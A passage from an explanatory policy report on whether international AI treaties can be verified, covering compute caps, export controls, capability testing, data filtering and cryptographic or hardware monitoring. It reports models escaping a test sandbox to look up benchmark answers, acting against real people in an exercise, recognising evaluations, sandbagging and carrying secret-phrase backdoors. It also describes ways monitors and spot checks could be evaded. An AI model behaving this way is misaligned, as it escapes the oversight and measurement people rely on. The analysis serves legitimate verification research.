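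An outright cap must be chosen more carefully. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals from 2025 that set one: the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last column applies the worked example's assumptions to each cap.

| Proposal | Licensing or monitoring above | Ban above | Chips to reach the ban in 100 days |
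|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 | 290 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10^25 | 2,900 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 | 10^27 | 290,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 | 290,000 |

The caps differ by a factor of a thousand, partly because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Their cap would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. The two highest caps would have allowed a training run ten times as large as the one in the example.

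A low cap is also much harder to verify. A site with 290 chips would draw about 0.3 megawatts, and satellites would be very unlikely to pick it out. Scher and colleagues therefore don't rely on finding sites from above. Their treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. At the assumed speed, a hidden group of 16 chips would need about five years to reach the banned level, though only 18 days to reach the level that requires monitoring. To enforce this rule, the parties would first have to find the millions of chips that companies have already sold.

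Both proposals also cap processing speed, Miotti and colleagues' at 10^19 operations a second and Aguirre's at 10^20. A system at the lower limit would need more than three years to reach 10^27 operations, and one at the higher limit would need about 116 days. A cap on speed thus gives other states time to respond if a government openly abandons the agreement.

Export rules limit only other countries' access to computing power. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 limited how much AI computing power most countries could import and required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally repealed the rule only in late 2026, according to an investment newsletter article, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026).

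A different rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because chips could be diverted, but it exempts many sales there to American companies.

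The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS (2026), said its new rule was meant to stop companies from evading export controls by renting chips in other countries. Customs officers cannot catch this because a rented chip never crosses the border. The rule therefore depends on knowing who the customer is, which a limit on computing power was supposed to make unnecessary.

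## Whether dangerous abilities can be separated from useful ones

An agreement could restrict the specific abilities that worry the parties instead of limiting computing power. It might ban models that can help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and allow all other models, regardless of who uses them or how much computing went into them.

To enforce a ban on a dangerous ability, testers would need to tell which models have it. Developers would also need a way to build models that lack the ability but are still good at medicine or programming. Otherwise the rule would in effect ban capable models in general.

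### Testing for an ability

Researchers measure what a model can do with capability evaluations, which are sets of scored tasks. A common test of hacking ability is the capture-the-flag challenge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a version in which testers ask the model to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. Scoring is easy because the model either retrieves the flag or doesn't. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, also runs multi-step simulated attacks. In 2026 it found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of them from start to finish.

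A model's ability to help build biological weapons is harder to test, since nobody can responsibly ask it to help build one and see whether the weapon works. Testers instead give the model safer tasks that need related knowledge and infer the danger from its score. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) notes that no benchmark yet connects such scores to biological risk for protein models.

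Passing a test is good evidence that a model has an ability, but failing is much weaker evidence that it lacks one. Suppose testers let a model attempt a break-in 50 times and it never succeeds. A model that succeeds on average once in every hundred attempts would produce the same result about 60% of the time. An attacker could run that model a thousand times and expect about ten successes. The testers would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

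The result also depends on how hard the testers try. Evaluations usually cap how much computing an AI agent may use on a task. AISI found that raising the cap changed the measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve, and even how fast the field appeared to be advancing. Better tools or some further training may also improve a model's performance. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters disabled, to get closer to a model's real limits. But a government with a large budget could go further than any tester. When testers conclude that a model lacks an ability, they have shown only that they did not find it with the effort they made.

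Tests can also overstate an ability. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, escaped from an isolated test environment to find a benchmark's answers online (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A tester who missed this would credit the model with solving problems whose answers it had looked up. Under a treaty, that mistake could lead to a false accusation.

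### Models that recognise a test

Leading models sometimes state, in the reasoning they write before acting, that they are in a test or a simulation, which makes good results harder to interpret. AISI met this problem while investigating a July 2026 incident in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5, during an exercise, acted against real people who were not part of it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the situation and tested several models in it. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of part of the analysis because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better than earlier Anthropic models, but they suspect this was partly because it was more aware that it might be under evaluation.

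Asking the models what they believed did not reliably show how they would act. Most of them often went ahead with attacks that, when questioned separately, they said would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has noted that it is in a simulation. Good behaviour is less reliable evidence in those conditions.

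They investigated what models choose to do, whereas a rule about dangerous abilities concerns what a model could do if someone wanted it to. A model that recognises a test can also distort measurements of its ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025 AISI published an evaluation of ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

In arms control, the state under inspection would have its own reasons to deceive. A government could train a model to fail at anything resembling weapons work unless the user typed a secret phrase, and ordinary testing would be very unlikely to find that phrase. Inspectors could train the model on similar problems, which may reveal the hidden ability. But they would need the model's weights to do this, and few governments would give those to a rival.

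### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can try to build a model that never acquires a dangerous ability, most commonly by filtering hazardous material out of the training data. In unlearning, they instead train a finished model further so that it loses particular knowledge. They can also train a model to refuse certain requests, but the model still has the knowledge.

Unlearning and refusal training are cheap to undo. According to the earlier experiments that Maiwald and colleagues review, a few hundred steps of further training can restore the lost ability at negligible cost. (In each step, the training program adjusts the model's weights once.)

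Filtering dangerous text out of the training data lasts much longer than unlearning. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dual-use biology from the training data of language models. The models' general abilities did not suffer, and they stayed weak on questions related to biological threats through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). Still, Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of reversing the filtering at under $100 for someone who already has suitable text and knows how to train a model.

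Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from AISI, then ran a similar experiment on protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein, but someone trying to design a more dangerous virus could use them too. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data.

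The filtering was selective. Larger models are usually better at predicting the effects of mutations. The filtered models gained only 36% as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered ones did for viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. When the researchers filtered out only some families of viruses, the models stayed about as good on the remaining families.

But the lost ability returned once the researchers trained the filtered models on the missing sequences. The table compares this with the earlier results. Its dollar figures for the two smaller protein models are based on the rental price that Maiwald and colleagues assumed for the largest.

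| What developers did | Model | What it took to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning or refusal training | Various language models | A few hundred steps, at negligible cost |
| Filtered out biology text | Language model with 6.9 billion weights | Up to 10,000 steps, for under $100 |
| Filtered out viral proteins | Protein model with 150 million weights | Up to 4.4 × 10^17 operations, for $1 to $2 |
| Filtered out viral proteins | Protein model with 650 million weights | Up to 4.6 × 10^18 operations, for about $15 |
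| Filtered out viral proteins | Protein model with 3 billion weights | Up to 2.4 × 10^19 operations, for $47 to $79 |

Training the largest protein model took about 5.7 × 10^21 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. Restoring its knowledge of viruses took less than half a percent of that. This is also about 4,000 times less than the limit of 10^23 operations that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets on further training, so a monitor enforcing the treaty would have no reason to notice.

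The cost of restoring a model rises with its size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, which is only a guess, restoring a model a thousand times larger would cost about $80,000, an amount that might deter a lone criminal but not a government.

The need to obtain the missing data may be a better obstacle. The estimates leave out the cost of finding suitable sequences because most of these sequences are public. The models did not readily learn about one family of viruses from data on others, so restricting access to the most dangerous sequences might limit both the original model and any attempt to restore it. Language models pose a further difficulty because a user may be able to supply the missing documents along with the question.

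Banned models are hard to define because filtered abilities can be restored cheaply. A filtered protein model that fails a test of dangerous ability could pass it a day later after $80 of further training. Cheating would be very easy under a treaty that counts only what a model can do as delivered. But a treaty that also counts whatever the model could learn with modest further training may ban nearly every capable model, including those whose developers filtered their data carefully.

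A newer technique would give inspectors more to examine. Maiwald and colleagues describe how developers can train a model so that hazardous knowledge collects in a small part of its weights, which they then delete before release. One training run produces a full version for trusted users and a reduced version for everyone else, and the two files are different. An inspector might be able to confirm that the reduced version lacks the deleted part, but it would be much harder to confirm that nobody has kept an unauthorized full copy.

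### Hacking and ordinary programming

Knowledge of biological viruses may be unusually easy to leave out of an AI model, because much of it comes from data that developers can identify. Hacking depends more on general programming skill. To break into a program, an attacker reads its code, finds where it behaves in a way its author did not intend, and writes code to exploit the mistake. Programmers do most of the same things when they fix bugs.

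In October 2026 Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly three trillion weights. The company said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. Constantin reports the scores on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
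| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new training would have raised the score by 57 points without the removal, and the removal prevented fewer than 10 of them, so about five-sixths of the improvement in hacking remained.

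The most likely reason is overlap with ordinary programming. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training, across hundreds of kinds of task. Its score on the company's test of long programming projects rose from about 56% to 61%. Practice at finding and testing faults in software probably helps a model exploit them, even if it never sees an attack. Alternatively, Moonshot may have missed some of the material, or K3 may have learned the basics of hacking in its original training, which the removal presumably did not change. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

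Negotiators would have trouble choosing a limit on such a test. If the treaty banned any model that solved more than half the tasks, it would ban K3.1 Pro with or without the removal. To permit only the version that Moonshot released, they would have to set the limit between 81% and 90.5%, and a small change within that range would decide whether DeepSeek's model was legal. The test would also have to be long to measure such small differences, because on 100 tasks a gap like the one between 81% and 85.7% could easily be chance.

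The parties could set the limit lower and give up the best programming models. The rule would then lose much of its advantage over a ceiling on computing power, because it would no longer spare as much harmless work. More models would also cross any fixed limit each year as they improved. AISI found that the length of the hacking tasks that leading models can complete on their own was doubling every few months.

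### One model behind two services

A company that keeps its weights private can leave a dangerous ability in the model and control who can use it. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

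Anthropic launched an earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 automatically handed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also handed over some requests related to distillation, which could pass Fable 5's abilities to a model without safeguards.

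Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so an inspector could not tell them apart by comparing weights. They differ in the software that screens requests and in the list of customers who may bypass it. Of Vaynman and Volpe's four attributes, conversion speed is a particular problem here. They suggested that adapting a commercial model for war might take hours, but Fable's operator may only have to change a setting. In AISI's July 2026 test, the testers worked without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models.

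The US export controls of June 2026 did not make clear whether they covered the models or their use. Because the weights are shared, a control on them would also restrict the safeguarded service. Controlling use instead would depend on safeguards that anyone with a copy of the weights could leave out.

Access controls have another weakness in an agreement between rival states. According to Axios, Anthropic deployed Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government. The model's safeguards keep certain abilities from the public, but a rival state would worry more about the US government having them.

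### What a provider can see

A company that runs a model as a service can examine users' requests and uploaded files, and link both to an account and a payment. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, a guide for business customers by the consultancy Forrester, lists a mandatory 30-day retention period for all traffic to these models. That gives Anthropic time to notice a pattern that builds up slowly.

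A single request often reveals little about the requester's purpose. A request to find the flaw in a login page could come from the page's owner, the owner's consultant, or a thief. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had the same difficulty when they tried to define intrusion software. An attacker can also divide a break-in into small requests that each look like routine maintenance, and spread them over several accounts or companies. A longer sequence of requests is more informative. Somebody who probes the networks of thirty unrelated organisations in a week probably doesn't maintain them all, though a security firm with thirty clients might look much the same.

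When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that the model's filters would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the filters trigger in 4% of a million sessions and that 100 sessions are serious attempts to cause harm. Even if the filters catch all 100, only 1 alarm in 400 is real. Anthropic can tolerate so many false alarms because an innocent user still gets an answer from a weaker model. A treaty monitor could not, because it would have to make 40,000 accusations to find 100 violations.

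Users also find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get past the safeguards. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated way to generate "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many requests, against the best-defended systems. According to Forrester, Anthropic said its testing of Fable 5 had found no universal jailbreaks. This is encouraging, but it depends on how hard the testers looked, as does a model's failure on a capability test.

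Verification programmes avoid some of these problems by checking the customer instead of interpreting each request. That may work well for a hospital or an established security firm. But it makes permission depend on the user again, which a rule about abilities was supposed to prevent.

A company also could not easily share what it sees with another state, because its records contain customers' unpublished research, their software and the weaknesses in their networks. Foreign inspectors who were given these records would learn far more than whether a treaty was being followed. Forrester warns its readers that "safety monitoring" and "potential government visibility" are now closely related.

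### When the weights are public

When a model's weights are open, the provider can no longer observe how people use private copies or apply its filters to them. As Constantin points out, nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it. Moonshot's removal of hacking material changes the weights, so it still has some effect on a private copy. If the protein experiments are a guide, though, a determined user may be able to reverse it.

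Safeguards on closed models therefore mainly delay the spread of dangerous abilities. AISI found in 2026 that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If an agreement covered closed models but let developers publish weights, it might delay public access to a dangerous ability by only about half a year.

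Keeping specialised models private might not be enough either. In October 2026 AISI published research on whether AI coding agents can rebuild biological tools from limited published information. If they can, restricting access to a tool may only delay people who have a good general-purpose coding model.

Public weights make a model easier for other states to test. A rival can download it and examine it for as long as it likes, including after further training, without asking permission. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly assessed Kimi K3 and found that its hacking ability trailed that of the leading closed American models. A public service such as Fable is also fairly easy to test from outside, since an inspector can open an account and see which requests the safeguards catch.

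An agreement might therefore be able to cover what developers release to the public. For example, states could promise that their companies would not offer models with certain abilities unless the models had safeguards, and each side could test the other's products. A promise not to possess such models would be much harder to check, because a government could keep its most dangerous model unreleased on its own computers.

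## Checking compliance while revealing less

In the invented example about inspections, a deal on satellites failed because monitoring would have exposed secrets, a harm of 16 to each side, when the agreement was worth only 10. If AI were in the same position, cutting the harm from each unit of monitoring by a little more than three-eighths would make the deal worthwhile, even if military AI became no easier to recognise. Engineers have proposed several ways to do this, most of which let a monitor learn the answer to a question without seeing the underlying material.

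Physicists have worked on a similar problem for nuclear warheads, whose owners want to prove that a warhead is real without revealing its design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes an experiment with neutrons, whose travel times help identify the isotopes in an object. The equipment measured only selected parts of this signal and compared them with the signal from a reference item. The test could reject a depleted uranium fake with high confidence when the reference was highly enriched uranium, without revealing anything else about the isotopes. The researchers have not yet tried it with plutonium.

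They did the filtering with analogue electronics. Digital circuits could do this too, but inspectors cannot currently examine every part of a modern chip for hidden functions. This is a more serious problem for AI, because almost everything a monitor wants to know about happens inside modern chips. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools, which both sides then have to trust.

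### Committing to records before a spot check

A developer can promise records to a monitor without handing them over. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different code, and there is no practical way to find a second file with the same code. Developers can add random digits to the file so that nobody can guess its contents and test the guess. For a training run, the procedure might be:

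1. The developer regularly saves a copy of the model's weights, along with the code and data for the next stretch of training.
2. The developer immediately gives the monitor a hash of each set of records but keeps the records.
3. Later, the monitor picks some stretches at random and asks for their records.
4. The monitor checks that these match the hashes, repeats the training for those stretches, and compares the result with the next saved copy.

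Cryptographers call the hash a commitment because the developer cannot change the records afterwards without the monitor noticing. The spot checks show whether the sampled records describe a real calculation.

Spot checks are much more likely to catch a large lie than a small one. If half the records were false, repeating five stretches of training would give the monitor a 97% chance of finding a false one. But in the experiments on protein models, restoring a model's knowledge of viruses took less than half a percent as much training as the model originally received. If a developer hid that much banned work in 5 of 1,000 stretches, a monitor who repeated 20 stretches would have about a 10% chance of choosing one of the five, and would have to repeat about 450 for a 95% chance. Tests that need less computation can cover every stretch, for example by checking whether the model has memorised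 some of the data it was supposedly trained on, but they are probably less conclusive.

The hashes reveal little except how often the developer saves its work. Commitments therefore reduce how much the developer has to show, but they do not by themselves protect the records it hands over for a spot check.

An accurate record of one run does not rule out another run that the developer never recorded. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to hash and time-stamp all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a similar design in which the monitor receives only signed hashes and the operator keeps the readable records. The monitor has to trust the devices on the cables but not the AI chips. Neither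 design reveals anything about chips in an undeclared building.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* focuses on what leaves the site, because hidden work is of little use until its results get out. All traffic would pass through a recording device. The monitor would occasionally select an output at random and ask the operator to show that a permitted calculation predicts it well. A better prediction leaves less room in the output for a hidden message.

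As an invented example, suppose each token of output could hide a hundredth of a bit and the site produces a billion tokens a day. The operator could then smuggle out about 1.25 megabytes a day. Smuggling out a trillion-byte model would take more than 2,000 years at that rate, or a little over two years at a site producing a trillion tokens a day. But the coordinates of a military target take up only a few bytes. The method is therefore much better at preventing the operator from removing a secretly trained model than at preventing an army from using it on site.

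These designs are at an early stage. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) combines several of them into a system that operators could quickly add to existing data centres. It is a working paper and invites other researchers to disagree with its approach. It recommends repeating the calculations on several different trusted machines, so that one compromised machine could not falsify a check on its own.

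### Chips that sign statements about their work

Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. In a process called attestation, the chip calculates a hash of the program in this area and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check the signature and confirm which program the chip ran.

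According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), attestation might show that a developer ran a particular safety test and got a particular result, did not train on a prohibited data set, or kept total training compute below a limit. The monitor would see the signed claim but not the model. Nvidia's H100 is the most relevant existing chip because its sealed area is on the AI chip itself, not on an ordinary processor beside it. Using such features to enforce rules on AI would require further research and development.

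A chip could also help prove where it is. In a scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, servers in different parts of the world send the chip a message and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. The monitor learns only a rough location and need not enter the building. But if a government extracted the chip's secret signing key, it could send the reply from another machine while the real chip worked elsewhere.

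That possibility makes the technology much harder to use for arms control than for commerce. A hospital might use a sealed area to protect patients' data from a cloud company that would risk its reputation by breaking in. Under a treaty, the suspect owns the chip and can take it apart in a laboratory. *Summary* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's update of Scher and Thiergart's work, warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. China might also reasonably hesitate to rely on signatures from a chip that an American company designed.

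One alternative is to place a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart thought in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Both sides would still have to examine the added processor and trust the enclosure.

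### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything more. A common illustration uses a red ball, a green ball and a friend who cannot tell the colours apart. The friend hides the balls behind their back, swaps them or leaves them in place, and shows them again. Someone with normal colour vision then says whether the balls changed places. Someone guessing would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, the friend can be confident that the balls differ but still does not know which one is red.

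The same idea can apply to a language model because its answers come from a long series of arithmetic operations. The developer commits to the weights, runs the model, and produces a proof that the answer follows from those weights. A monitor can check the proof without seeing the weights. If the cryptography is sound, the monitor learns nothing beyond the fact that the committed weights produced the answer, and does not have to trust the developer's hardware.

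The main obstacle is the computation needed to produce the proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) calls the burden of existing systems "prohibitive" and looks for less demanding methods. By 2026 a fast system could prove the computations of Gemma 3, a small language model, at about 86 tokens a minute, and checking a proof took seconds. Several machines working together could reach 1,855 tokens a minute. At that rate, proving that a model had processed ten trillion tokens, a plausible amount of training data for a leading model, would take about 10,000 years. Proving training would take even longer, because training requires extra calculation and leading models are much larger than Gemma 3.

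Faster proofs may not solve every case. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers an employer who wants to check an AI system's assessment of whether an employee is fit for work without seeing the medical records. Ideally, the check would reveal nothing about the records and take far less time than the assessment. But earlier theoretical work found limits on how quickly anyone can check some calculations that rely on an outside source of answers, even when privacy isn't required.

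A proof also covers only the calculation the developer chose to prove. A government could prove that a harmless model had passed every test while its army used a different model, so a monitor would still need a way to account for the chips the proof doesn't cover.

### A computer that both sides trust

Two states could instead build a computer that both trust with their secrets. Each would inspect the hardware and approve the program. One would load its model and the other its tests. The machine would release only the agreed result, then wipe its memory. The trusted data centre that Scher and Thiergart want for re-running declared work would be a large machine of this kind.

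*Auditor in a Box* describes a much smaller version, in which two parties sign a plan for the audit and a sealed area of a processor runs only that plan. Neither party can read the other's material or change the plan alone. The design assumes that each party may try to learn more than it should but does not want to be caught. That assumption might fit a company that could lose customers better than a government that expects a decisive military advantage from cheating.

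The result might be a test score, or it could come from an AI model that has examined the material. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor in a sealed environment reads a company's files and answers true-or-false questions from an outside organisation. It can answer questions that are hard to express as mathematics, such as whether a program works as documented. Each answer comes with a signature. The most private version uses a small model that runs entirely inside the sealed environment. A stronger commercial model could be a better auditor, but the company would have to trust that model's provider with some of its information.

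A true-or-false answer reveals at most one bit of information, but 20 well-chosen questions are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million. A monitor who was free to choose the questions could use them to find out, for example, how many chips a military laboratory had. The parties would therefore have to agree on both the questions and their number.

The AI auditor can also make mistakes. If it is an open-weight model, a dishonest party can download a copy and practise deceiving it in private. A fixed calculation, such as adding up chip-hours, is harder to manipulate but answers fewer questions.

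For model evaluations, the machine also has to confirm that the tested model is the one in use, since a state could submit a weaker one. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking that the tested and deployed models have the same code and weights. Even if the test is perfectly secret and no one cheats, it has the weaknesses of any capability test, and MIRI judges that AI abilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to measure them. Of these methods, sealed computing is the closest to practical use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers it possible today at a limited scale for calculations that are not very sensitive. That excludes most of the calculations rival governments would worry about.

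### What larger studies conclude

Baker and colleagues asked how monitors could combine such methods, drawing on published research and interviews with 18 experts. They divide the task into four parts. Monitors must confirm that

- the declared models and outputs came from the work that the developer described;
- the declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require;
- the known data centres did no undeclared work;
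- nobody has large hidden data centres or collections of chips.

A cheat can choose whichever part is weakest. If monitors had a 95% chance of detecting the first three kinds of violation but only a 40% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a careful cheat would build the data centre. Commitments, sealed chips and proofs mostly help with the first three parts and do much less to find a hidden site, so monitors would still need intelligence services, chip tracking and informants.

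The six layers that Baker and colleagues propose differ in how soon states could use them. Features inside the chips may eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but they pose severe security problems, and states might have to replace insecure chips. Operators could retrofit existing equipment with devices outside the chips, but interviews and whistleblower programmes would be ready sooner.

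Baker and colleagues focus on activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They think states could eventually verify a limit on leading models specialised for military work at that scale, perhaps by checking whether the training data concern weapons. This would make permitted and prohibited uses easier to tell apart, because a confidential test might let a rival check fine-tuning data for such clues without reading it. But they concede that much smaller systems may be enough for narrow military tasks. A general model that an army uses without special training would also leave no such clues.

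Scher and Thiergart are hopeful for a different reason. They found that the vast majority of the methods they considered needed years of research, but argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. For example, states could send inspectors to count chips and install cameras. This makes an early agreement more technically feasible, but it risks exposing secrets that the new technology was meant to protect.

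Harack and colleagues tried to make their conclusions robust by using worst-case assumptions. They assumed that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for highly sensitive work, which a treaty might have to cover. The table gives their ratings of whether states could verify several kinds of agreement.

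| Agreement | If implemented in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate the work of data centres | No | Yes |
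| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The change from "no" to "yes" for data centres matters most for a treaty on AI models. One scheme for achieving this would need special monitoring hardware and a data centre that the parties had verified together. The "yes" rating is therefore an informed prediction about equipment that states would first have to build and install.

Chinese and Western researchers have also begun to work on the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how the two countries could turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and stress that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more testing.

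Suppose both governments want to prevent the use of dangerous models. An inspector cannot directly check whether a model is dangerous. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* suggests a narrower claim, that a certain group of chips is running a specific model that has passed certain tests. A monitor could confirm this with a hash of the weights and a signed test result. A narrower claim usually requires less disclosure, but it may also cover less of what worried the governments. Some verification tools work for only one claim, so governments have to decide what to check before engineers can build them.

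### Daley's feedback loop

Daley's warning that better monitoring can leave less room for agreement is about a hypothetical treaty between the United States and China. Each country would declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let monitors follow it. Both could keep developing AI, but each would get some warning of the other's progress. Daley assumes that both want this. Daley also assumes, much as Vaynman and Volpe do for their cartel, that neither expects a small lead to last.

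The problem then develops in a cycle:

1. Better analysis lets a monitor infer more from the same data. A series of signed reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if the monitor combines it with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific publications.
2. The inspected state responds by restricting what it shares.
3. With less data, the monitoring state is less sure that the other is complying.
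4. Officials and politicians who dislike the agreement point to this doubt and demand a higher standard of proof.
5. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the inspected state more worried about spying.

The fourth step has a precedent in the debates over a nuclear test ban, where the standard for adequate verification was partly a political choice. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but how much this mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban emphasised the conditions that would make cheating easiest, while supporters emphasised its difficulty and risk. Daley expects similar arguments about hidden training runs. Some objections will identify serious weaknesses, and others will mainly be attempts to stop the agreement.

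The cycle is plausible, but Daley infers it from history, not from measurements in AI. The argument is most convincing for detailed records of power use, network traffic or chip activity, which future analysts could re-examine. It is weaker for a machine that releases only "compliant" or "not compliant", because better AI cannot extract a model's design from a single yes or no. But a long series of answers could reveal a pattern, and a monitor who sees only the answers may find it harder to persuade sceptics at home.

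Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that monitoring systems should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected state should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and disclosed. Inspectors' promises to ignore what they should not have seen would not be enough. Before a system is used, a technical body would test how much information it leaks when a monitor asks repeated questions or combines the answers with other data.

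There is some early evidence that researchers can check compliance while revealing less, at least on a small scale. Daley cites recent work on "minimal disclosure" that measured leakage in six limited verification tasks and found ways to reduce it. Engineers can try to lower a measured quantity, which makes it more useful than a general assurance of privacy. But these tasks are much simpler than verifying a whole treaty, where a hostile state could combine information from many sources over several years. Daley says it is conjecture whether monitoring of advanced chips could be made filterable against such an opponent.

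Daley also wants both sides to test possible ways of cheating under conditions agreed in advance, to limit disputes over the standard of proof. Independent teams would repeat the tests and report the uncertainty in their results, and a jointly trusted panel would handle the sensitive ones. An international group of scientists did something similar for nuclear testing, but spent two decades developing and testing methods that the test-ban treaty later adopted. AI would need much shorter cycles. Monitoring would also have to work during training, because discovering a banned run after somebody has copied the model is too late to be a useful warning.

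Daley expects these measures to slow the cycle but not end it. Checking what a monitor collects is also a form of monitoring, and some leakage is unavoidable. No agreement on inspectors' data can stop an intelligence service from drawing conclusions from other sources. If the parties do not trust the joint panel, its findings will not reassure them.

### Evaluators inside companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began a domestic version of this bargain, placing outside evaluators inside their companies while keeping the ability to redact confidential material. These arrangements may show how much evaluators can usefully report when they cannot publish all the sensitive information they see, and how often evaluators and companies disagree about what counts as confidential.

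Rival states would find the same arrangement much harder. An evaluator and a company in the same country can usually take a dispute to a court or regulator that both accept, and the evaluator has no army that could exploit what it learns. An inspector from a rival state might report a weakness in a military network to people who would use it in a war, and the inspected government could not rely on a contract to prevent this. Redactions would also be harder to accept, since they might hide either a legitimate secret or evidence of a violation.

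The United States and China have an official channel for discussing such problems, the AI talks that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition over chips, military uses and technological leadership leaves these talks vulnerable to disputes about access and verification. Joint tests on harmless models would be a relatively safe place to start, because the two sides could find out what information a monitoring system leaks before either had to connect it to anything secret.

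## Agreements about conduct instead of models

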